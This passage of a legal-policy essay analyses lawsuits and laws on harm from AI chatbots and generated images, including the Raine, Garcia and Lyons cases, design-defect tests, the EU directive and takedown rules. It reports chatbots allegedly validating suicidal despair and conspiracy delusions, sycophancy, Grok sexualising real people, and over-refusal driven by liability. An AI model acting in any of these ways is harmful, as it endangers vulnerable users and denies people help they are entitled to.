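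This distinction works well for an age check, which a company can add without changing any answer, but poorly for mannerisms. Garcia's examples include stuttering, filler such as "Uhm", and characters who insist that they are real people, all of which reach the user as text. If a way of speaking is part of the design, a lawyer can restate almost any complaint about an answer as a complaint about the system's design. Conway's reasoning about what made the conversations possible is also too broad, since it would apply to the mushroom encyclopedia, whose advice was possible only because the publisher chose to print it.

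The company's main defence was that the First Amendment protects its output as speech that users have a right to receive. Conway let the company rely on its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had let a beer vendor rely on the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. But the company still had to show that the output was speech, and she thought it had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining how they were similar. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves content moderation to a language model. Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage, so she could still decide otherwise after hearing evidence.

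In July 2025 the judge in *Garcia* refused to let Character Technologies appeal immediately, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The case settled in 2026 on undisclosed terms. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counts the settlement among the signs that litigation against AI companies is following the path of the suits against social media. As a precedent, *Garcia* is one trial judge's ruling on unproven allegations, which no appeal court reviewed.

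### *Raine* and the coordinated cases in California

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges a design defect and a failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. If a judge decided that ChatGPT is not a product, the strict liability claims would fail, but the negligence claims might continue.

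The Raines argue that a safer design already existed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they allege OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. This is good evidence that OpenAI could interrupt a conversation, but weaker evidence that it could reliably tell when to do so, because a filter can compare an answer with a copyrighted text but has no reference text for a dangerous conversation.

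OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had experienced suicidal thoughts for several years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI also blamed his misuse of the service (Kang, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, 2025).

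By then other families had sued. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve California cases so that one judge could manage them together. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. Murphy also paused further challenges to the complaints until a judge was assigned to the whole group. Courts usually decide whether something is a product when they rule on such a challenge, and no ruling on that question in the coordinated cases had been reported by early December 2026.

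A related federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, has not produced a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product either. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after conversations with ChatGPT that allegedly confirmed his belief in conspiracies against him. His mother's estate is suing in state court, while the federal case concerns his own death. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause its case because of the state one. Judge Richard Seeborg, who also decided *Bouck*, refused on 13 April 2026 and accused OpenAI of "repeatedly" misstating the law, as Hong reports. According to the claimants' law firm, Hagens Berman, he explained that federal courts often deal with product liability questions about new technology.

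California courts have traditionally applied product liability to tangible goods and not to services. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that courts should extend it to the features of social media platforms, and cites a March 2026 verdict in which a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed addictive features. The verdict shows that jurors are willing to blame a software design for harm to a young user, but because the jury found negligence, it does not establish that the platforms were products. Congress could settle the question for AI by passing a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, which would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law.

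### Suits by state attorneys general

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* reports that the suit has ten counts. Four of them allege unfair or deceptive business conduct, negligence and product liability account for two each, and the remaining two allege fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites advertisements that presented ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and useful for managing health, without mentioning that it makes mistakes. It also names Sam Altman as a defendant, alleging that he personally chose which features OpenAI released.

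Eight more states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, and secondly of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Texas also sued that month under its consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

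A deception claim avoids most of the problems with product law. The disputed statements are the company's own advertisements, so a court does not need to decide whether a chatbot is a product or whether its answers are speech. The state also does not usually have to prove that a particular conversation caused a death. But the claim may only make the company's advertising more honest. A company that openly described its chatbot as risky for distressed users could defeat the claim without making the chatbot safer, unless the state also proved that selling the chatbot was unfair.

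### Two tests for a design defect

Suppose a man who has lost his job talks to a chatbot every evening. At first, when he expresses despair, it suggests a crisis line and friends he could call. One night, four hours and 300 messages into a conversation, it stops suggesting help and starts agreeing that his situation is hopeless. He then harms himself.

The example resembles the complaint of Zane Shamblin's parents, who allege that ChatGPT caused the mental illness and suicide of their 23-year-old son. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a final exchange of about four hours. OpenAI acknowledged in an August 2025 blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. One likely reason is that the model bases each reply on the conversation so far, which consists largely of expressions of despair by the three-hundredth message.

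California courts use two alternative tests for a design defect, which the state's supreme court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines rely on this test. The test suits the example fairly well, because people do not need technical knowledge to expect that a chatbot which recognised a crisis at eight o'clock will not make it worse at midnight. Advertising that presents the chatbot as safe strengthens that expectation.

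But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) the same court limited the test to cases where everyday experience is enough to judge the design. OpenAI can argue that ordinary people have no settled expectations about a technology that became popular only in late 2022, and that jurors need experts to understand why safeguards weaken. Where a claimant sues also matters, because Florida's supreme court adopted the consumer expectations test in 2015 and does not require proof of an alternative design, while many other states require that proof.

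Under the other test, the court weighs the risks of a design against its benefits. It considers how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and how much less useful it would have made the product. In most states that use this test, the claimant has to show a reasonable alternative design. In California, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

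One alternative in the example is a second program that reads the whole conversation and displays a crisis line when it detects danger. Judges do not use a formula, but the comparison is roughly whether

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *N* × *H* > *C*

where *N* is the number of conversations with people in distress, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the failure rates without and with the program, *H* is the average harm of a failure, and *C* is the cost of the change, including any loss of usefulness. With invented figures, suppose the chatbot has 100,000 such conversations a year and fails in 1 per cent of them. The program reduces this to 0.2 per cent, which prevents 800 failures. It also interrupts 0.5 per cent of 10 million ordinary long conversations, or 50,000. If the interruption is a short message with a telephone number, the alternative is plainly better. If the program ends the conversation, the answer is less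 clear, because some of those 50,000 people may have nobody else to talk to.

National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) argues that this test is difficult to apply because nobody can trace a chatbot's answer to specific code that the company should have written differently. A claimant can avoid this difficulty by proposing a separate program to check for such failures, because they would only have to show that the check would have caught the failure, not explain why the model failed. The difficulty returns if the claimant proposes training the model differently. An expert would have to show that the retrained model would have done better in the conversation at issue without doing worse in others, and the only convincing way to do so may be to train that model.

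### Where the tests become difficult

A court can still apply these tests when a chatbot's answers vary at random, because it can judge the chatbot by its failure rate. A tyre that bursts on one car in ten thousand can likewise have a defective design. Proving the rate is much harder, because only the company can run the version the man used, with the memories it had stored about him.

A claimant could instead argue that a rare harmful answer is a manufacturing defect, like a crack in one bottle, because the answer departs from OpenAI's published rules of conduct for its models. The claimant would then not need to propose an alternative design. But a cracked bottle is physically different from the others, whereas every user of a chatbot gets the same parameters and only the random draw that produces each answer differs.

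Updates make it unclear which product the court should judge. Shamblin's parents blame the upgrade to GPT-4o. Florida's complaint lists successive models released under the name ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It also lists a memory feature that OpenAI introduced in 2024 and turned on by default. A court can treat each version as a separate product, but the parties then have to establish which version the user had at the time of the harm, and with which settings.

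Later updates can also be evidence. If OpenAI adds a safeguard after a death, the family will want to tell the jury that the safeguard was feasible before the death. The California Supreme Court allowed evidence of later improvements in strict liability cases in 1974, but the federal rules of evidence forbid using them to prove a defect. The estate of Soelberg's mother may therefore be able to use later updates to prove a defect in state court, while his own estate cannot do so in *Lyons*, a federal case. The court in Hamm treated the clinic's new filter as proof that the clinic could control its chatbot.

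Causation is the hardest issue in most of these cases because, after the chatbot answered, a person made a choice that led to the injury. Florida law generally imposes a duty to prevent another person's suicide only on those with custody of that person, such as a hospital. Conway found a duty on a different basis, that the companies had created a foreseeable risk by releasing Character.AI and were in a position to control it. In California, a defect can be a legal cause if it was a substantial factor in the harm, even if there were other causes. Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts therefore do not defeat his parents' claim on their own, and they might even help it, since he disclosed them to ChatGPT. The hundred referrals to help could also support either side, because they show that a safeguard worked and that the system kept detecting danger as the conversations continued.

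A California statute in force since January 2026 prevents companies from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. Companies can still dispute causation and blame other people, and they have the most room to do so when the user injures someone else. For example, Soelberg's mother took no part in his conversations, and he committed a crime by killing her. More than 20 suits against OpenAI were pending by June 2026, some of them brought by families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada (WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*). In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

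Responsibility also becomes harder to assign when one company modifies another's model. Suppose the chatbot in the example belongs to a small counselling app that rents a large developer's model and fine-tunes it to sound warmer. Experiments by Liu and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on apparently harmless material can undo a developer's safeguard against copying, and a safeguard for people in distress might fail in the same way. In *Garcia*, Conway held that the maker of a component is liable if the component is defective, or if the maker substantially participates in integrating it into a product and the integration causes the defect. She let Garcia sue Google on the second basis because Google had allegedly contributed technology to Character.AI and supplied computing services tailored to its needs. A developer that only rents out a model which behaves well by default would have a better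 defence. If that defence succeeded, the counselling app would bear the liability, although it can't inspect or repair the model's parameters.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union has addressed several of these problems through legislation. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 directive for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

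| | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Not mentioned | A product, including AI systems and software that people use online |
| When a court judges safety | When the producer put the product into circulation | When the product left the manufacturer's control, if that was later |
| Evidence | No rule on disclosure | A court can order disclosure once the claim is plausible |
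| Proof | Claimant proves defect, damage and causation | The same, but with presumptions that help the claimant |
| Harm | Death, injury and damage to private property above €500 | Adds medically recognised psychological harm and loss of private data, and drops the €500 threshold |

Under the new rule, a manufacturer keeps control of a product while it can supply updates, which suits a chatbot that runs on its provider's servers. A court could therefore judge the chatbot in the example as it was on the night of the conversation. The company could not escape liability by showing that an update introduced the defect, or that the chatbot had been safe until the company failed to supply a necessary update. As under the 1985 directive, a better version released later does not by itself make the earlier one defective. The court must also consider the effect of a product's ability to learn after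 its release.

The presumptions address the difficulty of proving how a model behaves. A court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. If the case is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault, but not merely because someone else contributed to the damage, which would favour a claimant like Soelberg's mother.

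A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes a manufacturer. This rule would probably cover the company behind the counselling app if it had fine-tuned the model without the developer's consent and made it more dangerous. If the developer authorised the change, both companies could be liable. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is responsible for it.

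European lawmakers kept the distinction between products and information. Recital 13 states that information is not a product and gives the content of e-books and media files as examples. A chatbot company could rely on this and on *Krone*, the horseradish case. But in *Krone* the CJEU reasoned that the advice had nothing to do with the newspaper as a physical object. A chatbot's purpose is to compose answers, so a tendency to encourage despair after 300 messages is a fault in how the software works. The case for a defect is weaker when the chatbot gets a single fact wrong, such as the cooking time of a mushroom, because that looks much more like the advice in *Krone*. The CJEU will have to decide which harmful answers count as product defects.

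The directive's list of harms clearly covers suicide and psychosis that a doctor can diagnose. The directive does not allow claims for damage to reputation, invasion of privacy, discrimination or purely financial loss, so it would not have helped the Munich publishers or a business in Wolf River's position.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, a presumption that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People who suffer discrimination or financial loss because of an AI system therefore still rely on each country's ordinary fault rules.

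Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Product Liability Directive into national law. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025 that would also remove the country's €85 million limit on a manufacturer's liability for injuries. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company until national law gives effect to it. Judges must still interpret existing law to fit the directive where they can, and the person may be able to sue the state for the delay. The new rules may not cover every version of a service like ChatGPT, which reached the market in 2022, before they start to apply. The directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, so a new model under the old name would probably be covered, while a minor update might not be.

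### Liability for words and freedom of speech

American companies also have a First Amendment objection. The free speech group FIRE, on its page about *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls Conway's treatment of it cursory and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. Conway cited cases in which families unsuccessfully blamed video games or *Dungeons & Dragons* for a death. The think tank AEI argues that her approach would deter companies from developing generative AI if other courts followed it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), Eric Goldman thinks such suits could "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", but finds it equally possible that early victories are giving plaintiffs false hope.

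Liability's effect on users is a more persuasive objection than its cost to the industry. A company that might have to pay whenever a distressed person comes to harm has a reason to stop its chatbot from discussing suicide, grief and violence altogether. A novelist would lose a useful tool, and a lonely person might get a helpline number instead of a conversation that was helping. Claimants rarely sue over conversations that a chatbot refused to have, so courts will not see the harm those refusals cause.

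Garcia's lawyers replied that age checks and filters for obscene material are not speech, and that requiring them would not change how the company offers any speech it produces (Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*). They added that even if the output were speech, the court should apply only intermediate scrutiny, which allows a rule that serves an important public interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary.

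The reply is strong for age checks, break reminders and crisis-line messages, because these don't change the chatbot's answers. It is weaker for filters, which decide what a user may read, and weaker still when a claimant argues that the model should have given a different answer. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, is the difficult case. It expresses no particular idea, and a company can increase or reduce it through training. But users encounter it only in the chatbot's words, and a jury would have to read them to judge it.

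## Takedown laws for AI-generated images, and audits of how takedown works

A product liability suit can take years, but someone whose face appears in a fake nude image usually wants it removed the same day. Several legislatures and governments have therefore extended notice-and-takedown rules to AI output. Their laws differ most in whether they cover the generator that makes an image or only the host that shows it.

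### Removal and retraining in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. The Measures apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including companies that supply a model through an API. They exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public.

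Article 9 makes a Chinese provider responsible as a producer of online content, so it cannot claim that someone else wrote the material. Article 14 adds a takedown duty. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it promptly, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report it to the authorities. Article 15 requires the complaint procedure that the Guangzhou court found missing in the Ultraman case.

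The April 2023 draft was stricter. It gave providers three months to prevent the model from generating reported content again, through further training as well as filters, and it included fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The agencies dropped the deadline and the fines from the final text, which still requires providers to retrain the model. The unlearning experiments suggest that providers would have struggled to meet the deadline.

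The Measures refer to other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law, for penalties. Where those statutes set none, the authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. The Measures also define illegal content broadly enough to include political speech that the government considers subversive. A provider may therefore have to train its model to avoid political criticism, just as it would for fake nudes. Users may find such retraining harder to notice than the removal of a web page, because no page disappears.

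### India's three-hour deadline

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. A service must now remove unlawful material within three hours of receiving a court order or a reasoned government notice, down from 36. If a person complains about an intimate or impersonating image of themselves, including a digitally altered one, the service has two hours instead of 24. Both deadlines apply to ordinary uploads as well as AI output.

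The amendment also defines "synthetically generated information" as artificial audio or visual material that looks or sounds real, so it doesn't cover a chatbot's written accusation against someone like Jane Roe. Services that let users create synthetic material must take reasonable technical measures to stop users from making unlawful kinds, such as intimate images of people who have not consented. The services must label the rest and, where feasible, embed permanent information about its origin.

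The Indian government thus treats a generator as an intermediary, while the Chinese agencies treat it as a producer. An Indian service that ignores the rules risks losing its safe harbour under section 79 of the Information Technology Act, which protects services from liability for third-party information. Many services qualify only if they do not select or modify what they transmit. Losing this protection is a serious threat to a social network that hosts an AI-generated picture, but a company whose model generates the picture may never have had the protection, in which case the threat means little.

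Three hours is too short to retrain a model and leaves little time to question a government notice. A network ordered to remove a satirical video of a minister has a strong reason to comply before consulting a lawyer.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a federal crime in many circumstances to publish intimate images of people without their consent, and it required certain platforms to remove such images on request. The criminal provisions cover a "digital forgery", an artificial or altered image that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. Publishing a digital forgery can bring up to two years in prison if it depicts an adult, and up to three if it depicts a minor.

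The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026. The person depicted, or someone authorised to act for them, must sign a request, give enough information to locate the image and state a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the duty, can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

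A service is a covered platform if it serves the public and either mainly provides a forum for user-generated content or publishes, hosts or makes available non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of its business. The forum test covers X and probably the Sora 2 app, but it does not naturally cover a private conversation with a chatbot. Even if a chatbot were a covered platform, the takedown duty applies only to images "published" there, and a picture that only one user has seen may not count.

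The second condition is broader, and the FTC has used it against "nudify" websites, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports that the agency wrote to twelve of them. In its template for those letters, the FTC (2026) objects in particular that the site has no process for requesting removal. The agency does not order the site to stop making the images, although it warns that other laws may apply. A nudify site could apparently satisfy this part of the Act by adding a request form and honouring requests, while still selling new pictures.

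The duty to remove identical copies has a similar weakness. A host can compute a digital fingerprint of a reported file and use it to find other copies. But a generator given the same prompt again usually produces a slightly different picture, which the duty does not cover because it is not an identical copy. The victim has to find the new picture and send another takedown request.

Takedown laws can more easily cover a generator built into a social network, because its output appears as a post with an address. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examines xAI's Grok on X, where a user can reply to someone's photograph and have the chatbot publish an altered version in the same thread. This combines making the image and distributing it, which used to be separate steps. The researchers sampled public conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026,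 after Grok's sexualised pictures had led to official investigations. In about 3 per cent of the roughly 50,000 conversations with a generated image, Grok had sexualised a real person without consent. Private individuals made up nearly a quarter of the targets.

Many of these pictures probably fell outside the Act, because Congress borrowed its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 statute that requires certain kinds of nudity or sexual content. In the Grok sample, 42 per cent of the abusive conversations involved removing clothing or increasing nudity, and 54 per cent involved putting the person in a sexualised outfit (the categories overlap). The Act generally gives a woman no right to the removal of a picture in which Grok has put her in a bikini, even if the picture is humiliating.

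It is less clear whether a company could be prosecuted for what its own model posts. The American Action Forum, a think tank, warns that a court could apply the criminal provisions to platforms, since Section 230 does not protect them from federal criminal law. The warning is based on the doubtful assumption that platforms which moderate content know about everything on their service. The crime requires knowing publication, which would be as hard to prove against a company as the state of mind in Starbuck's libel suit.

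### Minnesota's ban on the tools

The Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology* took effect on 1 August 2026 and applies directly to the generator. Anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software must not let users "nudify" an image of an identifiable person, or do it for them. Nudifying means producing a realistic image that shows an intimate part not shown in the original. The ban applies even if no one complains or publishes the result. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages.

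Minnesota's law exempts tools that require the user's "technical skill", which should protect ordinary photo-editing software. The exemption may also cover an open-weight image model that takes expertise to install and direct, although a skilled user could do the same harm with one. Another clause leaves Section 230 unchanged, so a company could argue that the user created the image and that federal law overrides the state's. Judge Seeborg's reasoning in *Bouck*, that what a model adds is the company's own creation, would be a strong counterargument.

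| | Who has the duty | What triggers it | Deadline | Main penalty | Does it cover the generator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2023 | Providers of generative AI to the public | Discovery of illegal content | Promptly | Penalties under other laws, or suspension | Yes |
| India, 2026 | Online intermediaries | Court order, government notice or victim's complaint | 3 hours, or 2 for intimate images | Loss of safe harbour | Yes, through a duty to take preventive measures |
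| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Forums for user content and sites that deal in such images | Request from the person depicted | 48 hours | $53,088 per violation | Only as a place where images appear |
| Minnesota, 2026 | Owners of tools that can nudify | Use of the tool | None, since the image must never exist | $500,000 per use | Yes |

A ban on tools avoids the problem of removed images reappearing, but a company whose filter works well, though not perfectly, could still face large penalties. Suppose a service edits ten million photographs a year for people in Minnesota and produces a prohibited image once in every 100,000 edits. It would commit 100 violations a year, with a maximum total penalty of $50 million. A court could impose far less, but the law has no defence for a company that took reasonable precautions.

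xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general on 27 July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment. TechSpot reports its calculation that 100,000 images could cost a company $50 billion, and its complaint that the law might cover shirtless men and harmless pictures of people in swimwear. Those examples are less far-fetched than they sound. Minnesota took its definition of an intimate part from its criminal code, which includes the breast, buttocks, groin and inner thigh of any human being.

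Consent is a more serious problem for the state. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, calls the law "ridiculously overbroad", although he dislikes nudify apps. In Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), he notes that it could apply to people who edit pictures of themselves. He adds that Minnesota's supreme court had already explained how to write a law narrow enough to survive a First Amendment challenge, in a case about real intimate images. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an early version of the bill but opposed the final one.

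The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replied that a company challenging an entire law before anyone has enforced it must show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweigh its valid ones. It argued that xAI had effectively conceded that the law has substantial valid applications. This is a good answer to the swimwear examples, because a judge could refuse to apply the law to them and leave it in force for other cases.

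Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law on 31 July and again on 4 September. He thought a company that feared irreparable harm would not have waited nearly three months to sue, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and called those issues "complex" (MPR News, 2026). On 2 October the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while xAI appeals (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons (CBS News, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*), so it reveals little about how the judges will rule.

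*Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that while the law was in force, before the September ruling, it changed how Grok worked in the state. xAI had told the court that it would have to restrict its image-editing features, which may also have prevented users from making some lawful edits.

### Error rates in copyright notices

The TAKE IT DOWN Act and India's deadlines rely on hosts to remove the right material after a complaint. The best evidence on how well hosts do this comes from copyright takedowns. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) drew a random sample from more than 108 million takedown requests, most of them about Google's web search, and lawyers in training examined the sample by hand.

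Nearly 30 per cent of the sampled requests were of questionable validity. In about 4 per cent, the link led to something other than the work the complainant had named, a rate that would mean 4.5 million such requests in the whole set. Another 15 per cent may not have identified the work or the infringing material well enough, and about 7 per cent raised a question of fair use. All the sampled requests appeared to come from automated systems, some of which kept reporting websites that had already closed.

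A "questionable" notice may still target infringing material. A notice with a vague description may concern a pirated film, and a possible fair use defence can fail. Only the one-in-25 figure describes plain errors. Google helped fund the research and had an interest in showing that complainants make mistakes, although Urban and colleagues state that it did not direct the work or review the results before publication.

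A second sample, of notices about Google's image search, came mostly from individuals and small businesses. Seventy per cent of these raised serious questions, but one woman had sent 53 per cent of the sample, and all her requests were probably invalid. Without her, the share falls to roughly 36 per cent:

(70 − 53) / (100 − 53) ≈ 0.36

One determined person can therefore distort both a takedown system and the statistics about it. Complainants may also lie. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* describes how Google removed a Press Gazette investigation from its search results in 2026 after a copyright complaint. The investigation was about Clickout Media, a company that buys news sites and fills them with gambling links. The complaint alleged that the investigation copied an unrelated article in The Verge, which a reviewer could have disproved in seconds. Nobody has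 identified the sender. Google restored the article by 31 March, but by then most of the public interest had probably passed.

### The audit of X

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment comparing how X handles copyright complaints and complaints about intimate images. The researchers generated nude pictures of five women who did not exist, and used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. Ten new accounts posted each picture once, making 50 posts. The researchers then posed as the women and reported 25 posts through X's copyright form and the other 25 through its form for non-consensual nudity.

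| | Copyright reports | Non-consensual nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | About 20 hours | No removals |
| Accounts suspended temporarily | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The obvious explanation is that a federal statute required X to act on copyright notices to keep its safe harbour, while the rule on nudity was only X's own policy. Li draws that conclusion, "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't," in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026).

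The audit also contains evidence of over-removal. X accepted all 25 of the researchers' copyright claims, which were probably invalid because the US Copyright Office does not recognise copyright in a picture that a machine generated without enough human authorship. X did check the form of the notices, since it had responded to a shorter message in an earlier trial by asking for more information. It apparently did not check whether the pictures could be copyrighted.

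Fifty posts are a small sample, and the number of independent observations may be even smaller. X removed each woman's copyright-reported posts within minutes of one another, so it probably handled them in batches. If the 25 failed nudity reports were independent, the true removal rate was very likely below about 11 per cent. If X treated them as only five cases, the rate could have been as high as 45 per cent. Even then, the difference between the two groups would be hard to attribute to chance. With five batches of each kind, the probability that all five successes would fall in the copyright group by chance is 1 in 252.

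Factors other than chance could also explain the result. The nudity form, unlike the copyright form, asked for official identification, which the fictional women did not have. X also had much more practice with copyright notices, having received over 150,000 in 2021. The posts averaged eight views, so a platform that prioritizes popular material might have left them until last. All the pictures showed young white women, so the results may not apply to other victims.

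This audit shows that in 2024 X could remove a nude image within a day but left 25 others online after clear complaints. It can't give a removal rate for other platforms, or predict what X does now that a statute covers both kinds of complaint. A broader study by the same team suggests that copyright law does not work nearly as well elsewhere. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that web hosts removed only 4 per cent of reported intimate-image links within 48 hours. The non-commercial complaints mostly concerned small websites, which have less to fear from a lawsuit than X does.

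### Compliance since May 2026

The news site Indicator checked the reporting forms of 16 platforms and app stores in the week before the removal duty took effect. By 19 May it had found a way to report fake intimate images on all of them except Apple's App Store. X had added an option that named the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Bluesky required complainants to have an account, which is a problem for people who don't use Bluesky but learn that a picture of them is there.

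Removal requires a complaint form, but having one does not show that anyone acts on the complaints. X already had a form in 2024. Repeating the audit now would be more informative, especially if it tested duplicates. In 2024 the researchers found that reporting one copy on X left an identical one online, even on the same account, and the Act now requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to remove known copies.

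The FTC has a website for complaints about platforms that miss the deadline, and in September it was still asking victims to use it (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). Complaints will help the agency find noncompliant platforms, but it can't work out the compliance rate from the number of complaints, because people whose images are removed on time have no reason to complain.

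The Act's passage alone did not deter people from sharing such images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, followed three forums from November 2024 to September 2025. In that period the House of Representatives passed the bill, and MrDeepfakes, a notorious site for fake pornography, closed within a week of the vote. The researchers used the forums' other sexual content, which these events should not have affected, to estimate what would have happened without them. Posts of fake intimate images of real people, and requests for them, rose above that estimate on all three forums.

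The two events were so close together that the study cannot separate the effect of the law from that of the closure, which probably sent users to the other forums. Its data also end eight months before the 48-hour duty began. The researchers found no sign that the forums were taking images down at that time. The FTC may find the duty hardest to enforce against such forums, since concern for its reputation will not make a site comply if it exists to share these images.

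Even perfect compliance would leave much of the work to victims. Li points out that victims have to search for the images, document them, report them and start again when the images appear on another site. Fake images also circulate in private groups, where the person depicted can't search for them.

### The risk of removing too much

Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that non-consensual images do serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". In an interview with Indicator, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University describes the Act's incentives as "shoot first, ask questions never". Platforms risk a large penalty for wrongly leaving an image online but cannot be liable for removing a lawful one in good faith.

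The TAKE IT DOWN Act also has fewer protections against false complaints than copyright law. The DMCA makes people who knowingly misrepresent an infringement liable for damages, and it allows counter-notices. The Act requires only a signature and a short statement of good faith from the complainant, and it does not provide for counter-notices. Congress could add both protections without changing the 48-hour deadline.

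Supporters have a good argument for speed. Li and colleagues cite research that attention to online content peaks within about 30 hours, so a careful decision after two weeks would come too late for most victims. Meta supports the law and told Indicator that it had complied for several months before the deadline. The Act also slightly limits the pressure on platforms, because it penalises a failure to "reasonably comply" and its immunity covers only removals based on facts that make unlawful publication apparent.

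Urban and colleagues' 30 per cent figure is a poor forecast of errors under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because most of the notices they studied came from software searching for films and music. A moderator can usually reject a false complaint about a news article at once, since the article contains no nude picture. The complaint against Press Gazette would probably have failed under the Act if a person had reviewed it.

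Consent is much harder to see, because a picture that a sex worker sells can look the same as one that a former partner has stolen. Pfefferkorn fears that hostile complainants will target sex workers and transgender people. She also expects the FTC to treat platforms close to the Trump administration more gently than others. A platform could reduce false complaints by asking complainants to prove that they are the person in the picture. But then victims would have to send an identity document to the company that is showing a fake nude of them, and some would rather not complain.

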